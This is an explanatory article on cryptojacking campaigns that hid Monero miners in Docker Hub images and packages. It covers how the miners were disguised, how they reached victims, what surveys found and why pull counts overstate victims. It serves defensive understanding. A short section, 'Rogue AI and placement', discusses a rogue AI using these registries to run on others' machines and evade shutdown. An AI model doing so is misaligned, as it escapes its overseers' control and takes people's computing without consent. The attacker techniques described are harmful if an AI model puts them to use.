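# Cryptominers distributed through container images and package registries

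## What are container images, package registries and covert miners?

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's machine without permission. Since 2017, some criminals have spread mining programs through registries, the public services from which programmers download ready-made software. Docker Hub is the main public registry for container images, while npm and PyPI store packages of JavaScript and Python code. Programmers and the automated systems that build and test software download from these registries constantly, and mostly nobody looks inside the downloads, so a miner hidden in an upload can arrive unnoticed.

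### Container images

A program usually needs particular libraries, configuration files and often a language runtime, and it fails on a machine where any of these is missing or the wrong version. A container image avoids this by packaging the program with everything it needs, plus a start command that specifies what to launch when someone runs the image. *What is an image?*, an introduction from Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, adds that nobody can modify an image once it is created, only make a new one or build on top of the old one. A container is the running environment that Docker creates from an image, and one image can start any number of containers.

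An image consists of layers, each of which records files added, changed or removed. In a small demonstration image that Docker offers to beginners, the bottom layer holds a bare operating system of about 8 megabytes, a later layer installs a web server, and another copies in a website. The step that sets the web server as the start command takes up no space.

Most image authors start with someone else's image and add their own layers. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, reconstructed this sharing across Docker Hub and pointed out that every image inherits the flaws of its base. It also inherits anything planted there on purpose. Someone who runs the finished image is therefore running the work of several strangers, though the download carries only the last one's name.

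Users can request an image by tag or by digest. A tag is a label such as "latest" or "3.18", and the owner of a repository (a named folder of related images on Docker Hub) can move it to a different image at any time. Someone who downloads the same tag on Monday and again on Friday may get two different programs. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image. Requesting an image by digest prevents such a switch, but Docker warns that it also stops the user from receiving updates, including security fixes. A user who gives neither a tag nor a digest gets the image tagged "latest".

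Docker's overview of its software explains what follows when a user types the command `docker run` and the name of an image:

1. The Docker client, which takes the command, passes it to the Docker daemon, a background program that does the actual work.
2. The daemon checks whether the machine already has the image. If not, it contacts a registry, which is Docker Hub unless someone has changed the setting, and downloads whichever layers the machine lacks.
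3. The daemon creates a container and adds a writable layer on top, where the running program can create and change files.
4. It connects the container to a network. By default, programs inside can reach the outside world through the host machine's own connection.
5. It executes the start command, or another command if the user typed one.

The command `docker pull` covers only the download. It leaves files on a disk and starts nothing.

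The last step is the one that matters to an attacker, because the image's author chooses which file the start command runs unless the user overrides it. Liu, Ji and colleagues note in *Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub* that this file is always the first software to run in a container and can launch other files. It can therefore start a miner alongside the database the user wanted.

Docker isolates containers from the host machine and from each other, which helps against a program that tries to read the host's files. It helps much less against a miner, which needs only processor time and an outgoing connection and normally has both. Users also tend not to check images before running them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 106 users (68 security researchers and 38 software engineers), and 97% cared only about what an image could do and had never questioned its description. Around 90%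 ran exactly the command that the image's developer had supplied, which can include options that turn off the isolation. The sample is small, and Liu and colleagues concede that it may be biased, but a group made up largely of security researchers seems unlikely to be more careless than the average user.

### Packages, dependencies and install scripts

A package is a bundle of code for a particular job, such as parsing dates, and is usually smaller than an image. Its manifest file gives its name, its version and the other packages it needs, which are called dependencies. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, reads the manifest, fetches the dependencies, reads their manifests, and continues until it has every package it needs.

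*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) uses the package dom-typer to show how installing one package can bring in others. Its manifest lists two direct dependencies. One of them, @babel/polyfill, needs regenerator-runtime, so a developer who installs dom-typer also gets that package without asking for it. Of the roughly 1.08 million npm packages in the paper's sample, 61% rely on at least one other package.

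Estimates of how many packages one install brings in vary a lot, partly because researchers count differently. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) worked out the full trees of 50 popular npm packages and found an average of 84 dependencies, 31 of them direct. That average is somewhat high because it includes the tools that a package's own developers use, which an ordinary install leaves out. The spread matters more than the average here. The standard deviation was 135, so at least one of the 50 packages must have more than two hundred dependencies.

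Python projects tend to have fewer dependencies than JavaScript ones. Arafat's sample of 50 popular PyPI packages averaged about 10 dependencies each. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports far more, an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies per package across 378,573 packages, but it counts a package again each time it appears in the same tree. So "hundreds of packages nobody chose by name" fairly describes a big JavaScript project, which may list dozens of direct dependencies, but exaggerates the number for a typical Python project.

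Developers also typically list a range of versions in a manifest instead of one exact release, for example anything from 4.2 up to but not including 5.0, and the package manager picks the newest release that fits. This allows both bug fixes and malicious releases to reach thousands of projects without anyone editing a manifest. A lock file limits the effect by recording the exact versions the package manager chose, so that later installs use the same versions until someone updates them. According to Arafat, npm creates a lock file by default and the standard Python tools do not.

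An install script is code that the package manager runs automatically during installation. npm's reference page *scripts* lists three that a package can define (`preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`) and explains that they can call any executable file, not only JavaScript. It also says that package authors should almost never need one, and that the only valid use is to compile code for the machine at hand. But several popular packages depend on install scripts, some to download ready-made programs. Python's rough equivalent is a package's own build code, which pip may run when it installs from source.

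Attackers like install scripts because they are fast. GitHub, which runs npm, explains that the malicious code runs immediately, without waiting for someone to use the package. For most of its history, npm ran such scripts by default for every dependency, however deep in the tree. Version 12 reversed this in July 2026. A dependency's script now runs only if the project explicitly allows it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, a post for the security company Socket, writes that npm skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and continues the installation.

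This blocks a lot, but probably less than it seems to. When version 12 came out, the npm team was still hoping to get it into versions 24 and 26 of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and through which most developers get npm. A ban on install scripts also has no effect on malicious code that runs later, when an application uses the package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package of this kind.

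### Who may publish

Almost anyone can publish a container image or a package. Docker calls Docker Hub a public registry "that anyone can use", and on npm and PyPI a person opens an account, picks an unused name and uploads the package. No human reviewer has to approve the code first.

The registries have put more effort into making accounts hard to steal. PyPI has required a second proof of identity at login since January 2024, according to the blogger Robert, and GitHub plans to stop npm users from publishing directly with access tokens that skip this check around January 2027. These rules protect the maintainers of real projects but do little to stop someone from opening a new account to upload malware.

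Docker Hub labels some of its images *Trusted content*. The core of this group is the Official Images, a curated set with short names such as "debian". Docker's team formally reviews each proposed addition to the set. Commercial publishers can apply for a Verified Publisher badge, which means that Docker has manually checked their identity. The badge rules out an impostor posing as Microsoft, but it doesn't mean that Docker has inspected every image Microsoft uploads. Trusted content also includes images from open-source projects that Docker sponsors, and "hardened" images that leave out unnecessary parts.

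Everything else is a community upload, with the uploader's account name in front of the image's name. Community uploads make up nearly all of the registry's repositories. Liu and colleagues collected data on the top 975,858 repositories and counted 147 official ones. The rest were community repositories from about 350,000 developers.

### Covert mining

Many computers, rather than a bank, keep copies of a cryptocurrency's payment record. In currencies that rely on mining, these computers compete to add the next batch of payments by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. More guesses earn more coins on average, but each guess uses electricity and wears down hardware, so honest miners worry a lot about efficiency. Cryptojackers don't have to, because their victims pay for the power and even a slow machine yields a profit.

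One ordinary computer might guess for years without winning, so miners join a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and divides the winnings by how much each contributed. So that the pool can pay the right person, a mining program contains either a wallet address, which works like an account number for receiving coins, or a login for a pool account.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched Docker Hub for malicious images and found that the tags of a single image could differ in operating system, processor type and even mining program, while the wallet address or pool login stayed the same. By matching these identifiers, the team found that several Docker Hub accounts with unrelated names belonged to one campaign. Some pools also publish each account's earnings, so researchers can sometimes estimate how much a campaign earned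 in dollars. Half of the images in Unit 42's collection used such a pool.

The coin in most of these images was Monero. Unit 42 gives these reasons:

- Monero hides its transactions, so investigators have trouble following the money and exchanges have less reason to ban the person selling the coins. (The pool statistics are a leak in this arrangement: they can reveal what an account earned, though not where the coins went afterwards.)
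- Its mining puzzle suits ordinary processors. Many other coins are only worth mining on graphics cards or purpose-built chips, which most containers cannot use, whereas every computer has a processor.
- It is easy to sell. Unit 42 put trading at around $100 million a day at the time.

The usual program for covert mining is XMRig, a legitimate open-source Monero miner that many people run on their own machines. Criminals choose it because it is efficient and easy to use, and they can change its code. They often set to zero the share of mining time that the program donates to its developers. Because XMRig is lawful software, finding it in an image does not prove a crime. Unit 42 counted an image as malicious only after linking its wallet address to earlier attacks.

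A miner can run for a long time before anyone finds it, because it does not have to steal files or damage anything. In a rented cloud, the first sign may be an unusually large bill. Palo Alto Networks sells software that detects miners, so it has an interest in stressing how long they can go unnoticed. But the claim is consistent with the attacker's incentives, since a cryptojacker earns money for as long as the miner runs and so has a strong reason to keep it hidden.

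### Rogue AI and placement

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control and tries to keep running. If the operators can switch off the computers it started on, it will need other people's computers, which is why people who study this risk are interested in registries. Placement means getting code to run, and stay, on machines one does not own. Cryptojackers have done this through public registries for most of a decade, and their campaigns are evidence of how far a stranger's upload can spread and how long it lasts before somebody removes it. A miner is a small program that runs on almost any processor, while a capable AI model is large and hard to run, so it is an open question whether the same channels could place a rogue AI widely with few people noticing.

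## How were miners hidden in Docker Hub images?

Most attackers made little effort to hide the miners. They took an ordinary base image, added a mining program, set the start command to launch it and uploaded the result under a free account. Some named the image after a well-known product, and others called it "xmrig". Several of these images still received hundreds of thousands of pulls or more. A pull is one recorded download request, so pull counts don't measure the number of victims.

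### docker123321

In May 2017 someone opened a Docker Hub account called docker123321, which eventually held 17 malicious images. According to CyberScoop's *Hackers mined $90,000 worth of Monero with a simple Docker Hub trick*, which draws on research by the security company Kromtech, the images were pulled about 5 million times in roughly a year. A Monero wallet linked to the attackers received just over 544 coins, worth about $90,000.

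Scripts inside these images gave the attackers lasting access to the victim's server and let them run any code they chose. They used this access to mine cryptocurrency. Shutting down the container stops an ordinary miner, but this access can remain after both the container and the image are removed. Kromtech warned that some servers might still be compromised after Docker had deleted the account.

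The $90,000 is the total in one wallet, so it includes anything else the attackers mined into that wallet and leaves out any wallet that Kromtech missed. It is also unclear how long the money took to earn. Liu and colleagues, citing Kromtech, write that the images earned the whole sum in 30 days, but CyberScoop doesn't give a period. Since the account was active for about a year, a longer period seems more likely.

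### azurenql

A second account, azurenql, was active from October 2019. *Attackers Cryptojacking Docker Images to Mine for Monero* (Chitwadgi and Rajewar, 2020) describes eight repositories on the account, two of them empty and six holding a malicious image. The paper reports more than two million combined pulls, but the counts it lists for each image add up to about 3.37 million. The most popular image had 1.48 million pulls.

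The account name, which suggests Microsoft's cloud service Azure, was almost the only disguise. The images had names like "53_57" and "234_122", all with the tag "442". These numbers match the mining servers that the attacker had rented. The name gives the last two parts of a server's internet address, and the tag gives the port (the numbered entry point) on which it listened. The names look like labels the attacker chose for personal use. A developer looking for a database would be unlikely to pick an image with such a name, which is a clue to how the images reached their victims.

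Each image contained Ubuntu (a common version of Linux), a copy of XMRig and a short Python script that ran as soon as the container started. The script counted the machine's processor cores so that the miner could use all of them, and changed a memory setting to speed up the mining. If XMRig was missing, the script downloaded it from GitHub under the inconspicuous file name "dlls". It then started Tor, which hides where traffic is going by relaying it through a chain of other computers, and sent the miner's traffic through it. A company that watches its network for connections to known mining addresses would see only a connection to Tor. Web servers don't normally use Tor, so the connection could still raise suspicion on a closely monitored network.

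Chitwadgi and Rajewar traced one wallet to a public mining pool, where statistics showed it had earned 525.38 Monero coins (XMR), worth about $36,000. The wallet was still earning in the spring of 2020. But the start-up commands in all six images sent their work to the attacker's own servers instead of the public pool. The total therefore excludes whatever those servers collected, unless the attacker passed it on to the same wallet.

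This campaign earned nearly the same number of Monero coins as docker123321. Their dollar totals, $36,000 and $90,000 respectively, differ almost entirely because of the price of Monero, which works out at around $69 a coin in these figures and $165 in Kromtech's. Dollar totals from different years are therefore a poor guide to how much mining a campaign did.

### Unit 42's wider search

In 2021 Unit 42, which had earlier published the azurenql findings, reported 30 more malicious images from 10 accounts, with 20 million pulls in total (its own list of image names shows 12 accounts). Many of the images were not disguised, and 13 of the 30 had "xmrig" in the account or image name. A few others have names that resemble routine parts of Linux, such as "kblockd" and "mdadmd", which might help a miner escape notice in a list of running programs.

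Matching wallet addresses tied azurenql to four more accounts: 021982, dockerxmrig, ggcloud1 and ggcloud2. The image names in Unit 42's list also support the link to 021982, which held two images, "66_42_53_57" and "66_42_93_164", named after the full IP addresses of two of azurenql's mining servers.

The additional images added over 10 million pulls to this campaign. So a single operator seems to account for at least half of the 20 million pulls, and the search probably uncovered far fewer criminals than accounts.

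Unit 42's estimate of $200,000 in earnings is less reliable than its count of images. Unit 42 had public pool statistics for half of the images and extrapolated to the rest. The extrapolation is accurate only if the other half earned about as much, but attackers who avoid public pools may well run larger or more careful operations.

Unit 42's count of 30 images is a lower bound. Its scanner recognised only simple mining programs, so it would have missed well-hidden miners. The count also required a wallet known from earlier attacks, which excluded new attackers with new wallets.

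*Operation Red Kangaroo* (2020), a survey by the container-security start-up Prevasio, describes images that hid their miners better by fetching them only once the image was run. One downloaded XMRig's source code from GitHub, compiled it and began mining. Another contacted a hacked web server and downloaded a mining program disguised as a JPEG. A scanner that only reads the files in an image would not find a miner in either case.

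### The images Flare found

In *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub*, a report for the security company Flare, Morag (2025) described a group of 64 images uploaded between June 26 and September 15, 2021. By the time of the report, they had been pulled 6,498,377 times, an average of about 100,000 pulls each.

These images were disguised only by their names, which were those of common server software such as MySQL, Redis, WordPress, Jenkins or Gradle. The account names and tags were strings of hexadecimal characters (0–9 and a–f), which look machine-generated. Inside the "Gradle" image, Morag found a basic Ubuntu-like system, a folder called "xmrig" and a folder called "Gradle" whose only file was a miner. The start command ran that file. Anyone who wanted the real Gradle, a tool for building software, would have quickly noticed that it was missing.

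All 64 images were between 313 and 316 megabytes, which is strange for a collection supposedly ranging from databases to programming languages. None had a star, Docker Hub's version of a "like". Morag takes the combination of millions of pulls and no stars as a strong sign that machines or deceived people pulled the images. The lack of stars is weak evidence by itself, since few people rate container images, but it is more persuasive together with the missing software.

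Morag also found a newer group of ten images with names that suggest AI work, such as "ai-train", "predict" and "tensor-train-vis". Together they had only 31,462 pulls and again no stars. At start-up, a script launched Tor and then the miner. The miner had the same name as the image, so a developer who glanced at the running programs in a "predict" container would see one called "predict".

This operator had also stopped sharing one wallet among many images. Morag counts ten wallets for the ten images, so matching wallets, which exposed azurenql's other accounts, would have revealed little here. Flare searched the files inside Docker Hub images for "xmrig" and grouped the results by similarity. This method catches operators even if they change wallets, but it can miss them if they rename everything.

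Morag estimates that the newer group earned 35 to 40 XMR ($5,200 to $6,300) over about four months. He bases the estimate on "transaction analysis", which he doesn't explain. Monero hides its transactions, so the figures presumably come from mining pools' payout records.

| Campaign | Images | Pulls | Estimated earnings | Disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docker123321 (2017–2018) | 17 | about 5 million | just over 544 XMR, $90,000 | not described by CyberScoop |
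| azurenql (2019–2020) | 6 | about 3.4 million | 525 XMR, $36,000 | account name like Microsoft's Azure |
| Unit 42's set (2021) | 30 | 20 million | $200,000, partly extrapolated | often none |
| Flare's older group (uploaded 2021) | 64 | 6.5 million | no estimate | names of server software |
| Flare's AI-themed group | 10 | 31,462 | 35–40 XMR, $5,200–6,300 | names that suggest AI tools |

Income wasn't proportional to pulls. The AI-themed images had under 1% of azurenql's pulls but brought in about 7% as many coins, although mining conditions had changed in the years between.

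### How the images reached victims

A miner earns nothing until someone starts the container. A user may start it after mistaking the image for something else, or an intruder who can send commands to the user's server may start it there.

Users could easily mistake some of these images for ordinary software. Liu and colleagues found an image called mitradomining/ffmpeg, named after a popular program for converting video. Its start command ran a Bitcoin miner that was also called "ffmpeg". *Analysis on Docker Hub Malicious Images* (Chierici, 2023), written for the security company Sysdig, describes miners named after common open-source software, including Liferay, a system for building websites. Chierici thinks users most often pick up such images by copying commands from blogs and forums. This seems plausible, because few people would accidentally type a stranger's account name before the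 name of an image.

Some images ran a miner alongside a web page or working software. Prevasio found one that showed a web page with the heading "Do not Block This App!!!!!!!" while it mined in the background. Another contained a working copy of Jenkins, which programmers use to build and test software automatically, along with several copies of the miner XMRig. A victim could use this image for months without complaint because Jenkins worked as expected. Prevasio couldn't tell whether whoever uploaded such an image meant harm, and noted that developers with infected machines sometimes publish malware without knowing it.

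The Docker daemon, which downloads images and starts containers, normally accepts commands only from its own machine, but an administrator can let it accept them over the network. If the administrator opens this connection to the whole internet and requires no password, anyone who finds the server can make it run any image on Docker Hub. The server downloads the image itself, as it would for its owner, so the intruder doesn't need anyone to mistake the image's name for another.

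Trend Micro, a security company whose research now appears under the name TrendAI, caught an attack of this kind with a honeypot, a decoy server that invites attacks so that researchers can study them. In TrendAI's *Malicious Docker Hub Container Images Used for Cryptocurrency Mining*, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker uploads two images to Docker Hub, "alpine" and "alpine2". Alpine is a small version of Linux and one of the most popular base images.
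2. A container made from "alpine" scans the internet for Docker servers that accept orders from anyone.
3. It sends each server it finds a command to run "alpine2".
4. The server downloads "alpine2" from Docker Hub and starts it, and the container mines Monero with XMRig.

TrendAI believes that the attacker chose the names to trick developers, and they may have tricked some. But a script picked the image, so the attack would have worked equally well with nonsense names. The familiar names probably helped the attacker more when an administrator later looked through the list of containers.

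Morag found the same method still in use in 2025. Flare's investigation began with an image called renegadefuel, which attackers were trying to run on exposed Docker servers.

An intruder can run a miner without a malicious image. TrendAI mentions another attack in which a container based on the ordinary Alpine system hosted a miner and a program for flooding websites with traffic. But Docker Hub stores images for free, and an attacker who puts the miner in one can have Docker download and run it with one command.

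No one has published a breakdown of how many pulls came from each method, but the image names suggest that intruders made many of the pulls in the largest campaigns. Nobody looking for ordinary software would choose "53_57" or "xmrig4". Someone who wanted to mine might choose "xmrig4", but that would not explain "53_57". Unit 42 also writes that it had seen attackers deploy miners from Docker Hub images for several years before its search. The Sysdig images that imitated real products were much less popular, and Chierici concludes from their download counts that they had tricked "hundreds of users".

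The images in Flare's older group have convincing product names and millions of pulls. An operator starting them on other people's servers would explain those pulls better than Morag's suggestion that scripts, templates and badly configured build systems may have pulled the images automatically. A script would have to include the account name, and it's hard to see how a random string of characters would end up in so many scripts. Morag's pattern for these images also has a hexadecimal tag in place of the default "latest". If there was no "latest" version, anyone who typed the name without a tag would have received an error message. This explanation is an inference from names and tags, and nobody has observed it directly.

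### How common are malicious images?

People found these campaigns by following leads, so the campaigns can't show what share of Docker Hub images is malicious. Several groups have tried to measure that share, and their results seem to differ greatly.

Liu and colleagues collected 2,227,244 images in 2020, checked about 20,000 of them for malware, and reported 42 as malicious. Dividing 42 by the full collection would therefore understate the rate of malicious images. The team checked the latest image from each official repository, from the 10,000 most popular community repositories, and from another 10,000 drawn evenly from the rest of the popularity ranking.

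The team then extracted the programs that run when a container starts and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 50 antivirus products. If at least five products flagged a program, the team ran it in a test container to confirm that it was malicious. They found 13 malicious programs in 17 images, or about 1 in 1,200 images. None of the 17 were official images.

Liu and colleagues found the remaining 25 malicious images in a follow-up search of 132 images, made up of other recent images in the same repositories and other popular images by the same developers. About a fifth were malicious, so once a registry has found one bad image, checking the rest of that developer's uploads is an efficient next step. The 42 malicious images aren't all miners, since they include some that gave an attacker remote control. The team examined files without running every image,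 so it couldn't detect an image that downloads its miner after starting.

To avoid that blind spot, Prevasio tried to run every public image on Docker Hub. It used 800 machines for a month to start each image in an isolated environment, watch what it did and scan its files with an antivirus program. Of about 4 million images, 10% could not be downloaded and another 1% had no Linux version. Prevasio classed 6,432 images, or 0.16% of the total, as malicious or potentially harmful.

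That category is broad. It includes 1,269 images with hacking tools, most of which are openly described as such and meant for people testing their own company's defences. Another 1,482 images contained flatmap-stream, a malicious npm package that steals Bitcoin. Developers had evidently installed it unknowingly as part of a larger package they wanted, then built it into their images. The largest group was miners, with 2,842 images, most of them openly described as miners.

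It is hard to decide whether to count openly labelled miners, because many people legitimately download them to mine on their own machines. Prevasio counted them all because an employee who runs a miner at work is probably misusing the company's computers. A better reason is that an intruder on an exposed server can use an openly labelled image as easily as a disguised one. Several of the images that Unit 42 tied to real attacks had "xmrig" in their names. But a survey that looks only at images can't show whether a miner is used illegally, because that depends on where someone runs it.

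The miners Prevasio found had 129.5 million pulls in total. Five images, one called "monero-miner" and four from a single account, accounted for about 70 million of those pulls.

Sysdig's survey found the highest rate of malicious images, labelling 1,652 of more than 250,000 as malicious, or 0.66%. Over several months, its researchers examined recently updated Linux images, leaving out official images and those from verified publishers. As Chierici explains, an automated system extracted internet addresses, links and secrets (passwords and access keys) from each image's layers, and checked the addresses and links against services that track malicious ones.

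besthub.dev's *Hidden Threats in Docker Hub* gives the breakdown: 608 images with miners, 281 with embedded keys, 266 with tools for getting around network restrictions, and smaller groups that contained links to suspicious or newly registered sites. An embedded key can be a back door. It can also be the work of a careless developer who left a cloud password in a file, and Chierici acknowledges this. In that case the developer is the likely victim, and calling the image malicious is misleading.

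A broad definition therefore explains a good deal of Sysdig's high rate. Counting only miners brings the surveys much closer together:

| Survey | Images checked | Method | All flagged images | Miners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2020) | about 20,000 | antivirus check of start-up programs, then a test run of suspicious ones | 17 (0.08%) | at most 0.08% |
| Prevasio (2020) | about 4 million | ran the images and scanned their files | 6,432 (0.16%) | 2,842 (0.07%) |
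| Sysdig (2022) | over 250,000 | searched layers for addresses, links and secrets | 1,652 (0.66%) | 608 (0.24%) |

The apparent gap of several hundred times, from 1 in 53,000 to 1 in 150, shrinks to a factor of about three. The choice of images probably explains part of the remaining difference. Sysdig examined recently updated community images, where active campaigns are most likely to be, while Prevasio's 4 million included years of abandoned projects. Mining may also have become more common between 2020 and 2022. The surveys' methods differ too much to separate these explanations.

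The number of images also overstates the number of attackers in some cases and makes them harder to count in others. Chierici found several disguised miners with identical layers, each under a different account that had published nothing else, which suggests one person or a shared set of instructions. *Researchers at Sysdig find over 1650 malicious containers in public Docker Hub*, an entry in CNCF TAG Security's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, notes that most attackers upload only a couple of malicious images. Liu and colleagues checked known offenders' other uploads, but this method would find nothing more in an account with a single image.

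More recent research has covered more of Docker Hub but has not focused on miners. *Dr. Docker*, a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, crawled about 12 million repositories and scanned 33,952 images for five kinds of threat, including malware. It selected influential images, mostly ones that many other images build on. This is a sensible way to find flaws that spread but a poor way to find miners, because few people would build software on a mining image.

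Kapelinski and colleagues, who adapted some of the study's code for their own 2026 survey, note that the study used a corporate antivirus product to identify malware, which they consider an obstacle to reproducing its malware results. They compare its findings on vulnerabilities and secrets with their own but do not report how many malicious images it found. Their six scanners checked 52,895 images for known vulnerabilities, exposed secrets and unsafe settings, but not for malware. These images account for 84.7% of all recorded pulls on Docker Hub, the largest share covered by any of these studies, but the survey does not estimate how many miners Docker Hub hosts.

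Sysdig excluded official and verified images because it assumed the danger lay in community uploads. Liu and colleagues' check of the official repositories supports that assumption, but attackers can also compromise images from reputable projects. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, found no signs of supply-chain attacks in its own sample of images. However, it reports that in March 2026 attackers put an infected file directly into the container image of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, in the project's official repositories.

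## What does a count of millions of pulls measure?

The number of pulls can be much larger than the number of infected machines, because one machine can pull the same image thousands of times, and a pull doesn't have to start the miner or even download it. When Unit 42 reported 30 malicious images with 20 million pulls, TechRadar ran the story as *Malicious Docker Hub containers infect 20 million with cryptomining malware*, which counts every pull as a victim. Nobody has published the number of machines behind these pulls. In the campaigns with enough data for a rough check, it was probably far smaller than the number of pulls.

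### What Docker counts

An image's manifest is a short file that lists the image's layers. Docker explained in 2020 that a pull consists of one or two requests for the manifest, followed by a request for each layer the machine lacks. If the machine already has every layer, it downloads nothing further.

Under Docker's current definition, a pull includes a version check, which tests whether an image or tag exists, and any download that follows. If an image has versions for several processor types, each counts as a separate pull. Docker's *Insights and analytics*, a guide to the usage reports that some publishers receive, defines total pulls as the sum of downloads and version checks.

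Docker wrote these definitions for usage limits and publishers' reports, so the public counter on an image's page may work slightly differently. It seems to count pulls at least as broadly. LinuxServer.io, a group that publishes many images, wrote in the forum thread *Users hammering the hub with docker pulls* that its public statistics included attempts that downloaded nothing.

Docker has much better data than the public counter. Its reports for publishers separate downloads from version checks and count distinct users and IP addresses. Figures like these for azurenql or docker123321 would make it much easier to estimate how many machines were involved. But Docker provides the reports only to verified publishers and the open-source projects it sponsors, and the researchers who found the mining campaigns worked from the public totals.

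A pull count can also understate the number of victims. A company may download an image once and copy it to hundreds of its own servers, and users can start any number of containers from one downloaded image. The count therefore isn't a strict upper limit on victims, although overcounting is probably a much larger source of error.

### Repeated and automated pulls

LinuxServer.io started its thread because a new image with few users was receiving about one pull per second. The group suspected a script that kept retrying. At that rate, a single faulty script produces a million pulls in less than twelve days.

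The owner of another ordinary image reported a more extreme case in the thread *2 Million Pulls in 12 days!*. The count was 2.04 million and rose to 3.8 million over the next three days, or about 586,000 pulls a day. The owner thought a runaway process was a more likely cause than genuine popularity.

Automation also dominates Docker Hub as a whole. In 2020, Docker wrote that 1% of its anonymous users made roughly 30% of all downloads. It counted more than 13.6 billion pulls a month from 11.3 million developers, build services and other platforms, or about 1,200 pulls per user, which hardly anyone would make by hand.

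Some of this automation never downloads an image. Updatecli's *docker hub rate limit* explains that the tool, which checks for new software versions, can use up a user's allowance of pulls just by requesting manifests. Security researchers add pulls too. Kapelinski and colleagues' crawler pulled images from 5.6 million repositories to find which layers they shared. A survey like this makes only a few pulls per repository, so it can noticeably raise a count of 60 but not a count of a million.

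Docker began limiting pulls in November 2020. A user who hasn't logged in can now make 100 pulls every six hours from one IP address, or 400 a day. Free accounts get 200 every six hours, and paying customers have no limit. The docker123321 account and nearly all of azurenql's known activity predate these limits, so a single server could have pulled their images any number of times.

Even with the limits, a large total doesn't require many machines. Flare's older group of images was pulled about 6.5 million times between mid-2021 and December 2025. Eleven addresses pulling constantly at today's anonymous limit could have produced all of those pulls. That probably isn't what happened, but the total alone can't rule it out.

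### Deceived users or hacked servers

Morag attributes the pulls of Flare's older images to scripts and deceived users. Unit 42 has seen attackers deploy miners from Docker Hub on clouds they had already broken into. If intruders made most of the pulls, the count mainly measures how often attackers deployed the miners themselves.

At first sight, the docker123321 images could support either reading. Many had the names of ordinary server programs, such as "tomcat", "mysql" and "cron". Kromtech's *Cryptojacking invades cloud. How modern containerization trend is exploited by attackers* (2018), the research behind CyberScoop's story, gives the hypothetical example of an inexperienced user pulling "tomcat" by mistake. But it also describes the usual attack as uploading an image to a registry and then pulling it onto the victim's machine.

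A victim's account fits the second description. A reader commenting on LWN's *Backdoored images downloaded 5 million times finally removed from Docker Hub* (2018) quotes someone who found the image on a company server after a firewall mistake exposed Docker's control connection. The victim concluded that the attackers were scanning the internet for such servers.

The images' design also suggests that intruders, rather than ordinary users, were running them. Several of their scripts wrote to system folders on the host machine, which a container can't normally reach unless whoever starts it grants access with an extra option. An intruder would add that option, but a user who typed a plain `docker run` would not. This is good evidence but not proof, because some users may have copied a command that included the option.

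The same LWN reader pointed out that an attacker with this much control could make the server download an image from anywhere. Another replied that deleting the account would at least have interrupted the attacks until the attacker uploaded the images again. Attacks like these use Docker Hub only as a file host and rely little on its users' trust. Unit 42 notes, however, that attackers often choose Docker Hub because it is the default registry.

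In one campaign, researchers could compare pulls with a list of targets. Unit 42's *Graboid* describes a 2019 worm that spread between exposed Docker servers and mined Monero on them. The worm's target list had 2,034 addresses. Its two main images had just over 10,000 and just over 6,500 pulls, or about eight pulls per target in total. In a simulation, the researchers assumed that 30% of the targets would fail, which would leave 1,400 infected servers, or about twelve pulls for each.

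The ratio could easily have been much higher. Every 100 seconds, each infected server picked a random address from the list and told the server there to run the worm's image. At that rate, 1,400 infected servers would send 1.2 million commands a day. Most of these commands can't have registered as pulls, presumably because the target already had the image or because the worm infected fewer servers than the simulation assumed. A worm that requested the image again each time could have passed a million pulls within a day without infecting any new servers.

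Unit 42 also searched the internet for Docker servers that accepted commands from anyone and found just over 2,000. The azurenql account appeared in the same year and reached about 3.4 million pulls, or roughly 1,700 for each of those servers. The server count leaves out some possible victims, because exposed servers come and go and attackers have other ways in. Wiz's *Pause off my cluster*, for example, describes intruders who launched miners from Docker Hub on open Kubernetes clusters, which are centrally managed groups of machines that run containers. But there would have to be an enormous number of exposed machines for each of the 3.4 million pulls to represent a different victim.

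Some pulls come from machines that the miners signed up to use, rather than from deceived users or hacked servers. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes an operation that Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. The operators automatically opened free accounts with services that build and run software, including more than 30 on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. They used the free computing time to mine, with more than 130 images stored on Docker Hub, while the services paid for the electricity. A single job on GitHub started over 30 containers.

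### A high rank and a tiny share of traffic

A million pulls is a lot for one repository and very little for Docker Hub. In their 2026 crawl of 12.7 million repositories, Kapelinski and colleagues counted 663.8 billion pulls in total. The median repository had 62. Grouping their figures into wider bands shows how uneven the distribution is:

| Pulls per repository | Repositories | Share of all pulls |
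|---|---|---|
| 1 billion or more | 113 | 60.6% |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 14,912 | 36.5% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 614,807 | 2.9% |
| under 1,000 | 12,050,759 | under 0.1% |

About 15,000 repositories, or 0.12%, have a million pulls or more. The most popular azurenql image, with 1.48 million, would be among them. The images in Flare's older group averaged about 100,000 pulls, enough to put an image in the top 0.5%.

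These ranks seem impressive mainly because most repositories are barely used. A repository needs 20,781 pulls to reach the top 1%. A new image pulled once per second, as LinuxServer.io's was, would pass that threshold in under six hours.

The miners account for a very small share of Docker Hub's traffic. The 20 million pulls in Unit 42's set equal 0.003% of the 2026 total, but this understates their share because the total has grown a lot since Unit 42 did its search. Docker (2020) put it at 130 billion in November 2019. Monthly traffic is a fairer comparison. At the 2020 rate of 13.6 billion pulls a month, Docker Hub handled 20 million in a little over an hour.

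### Earnings per pull

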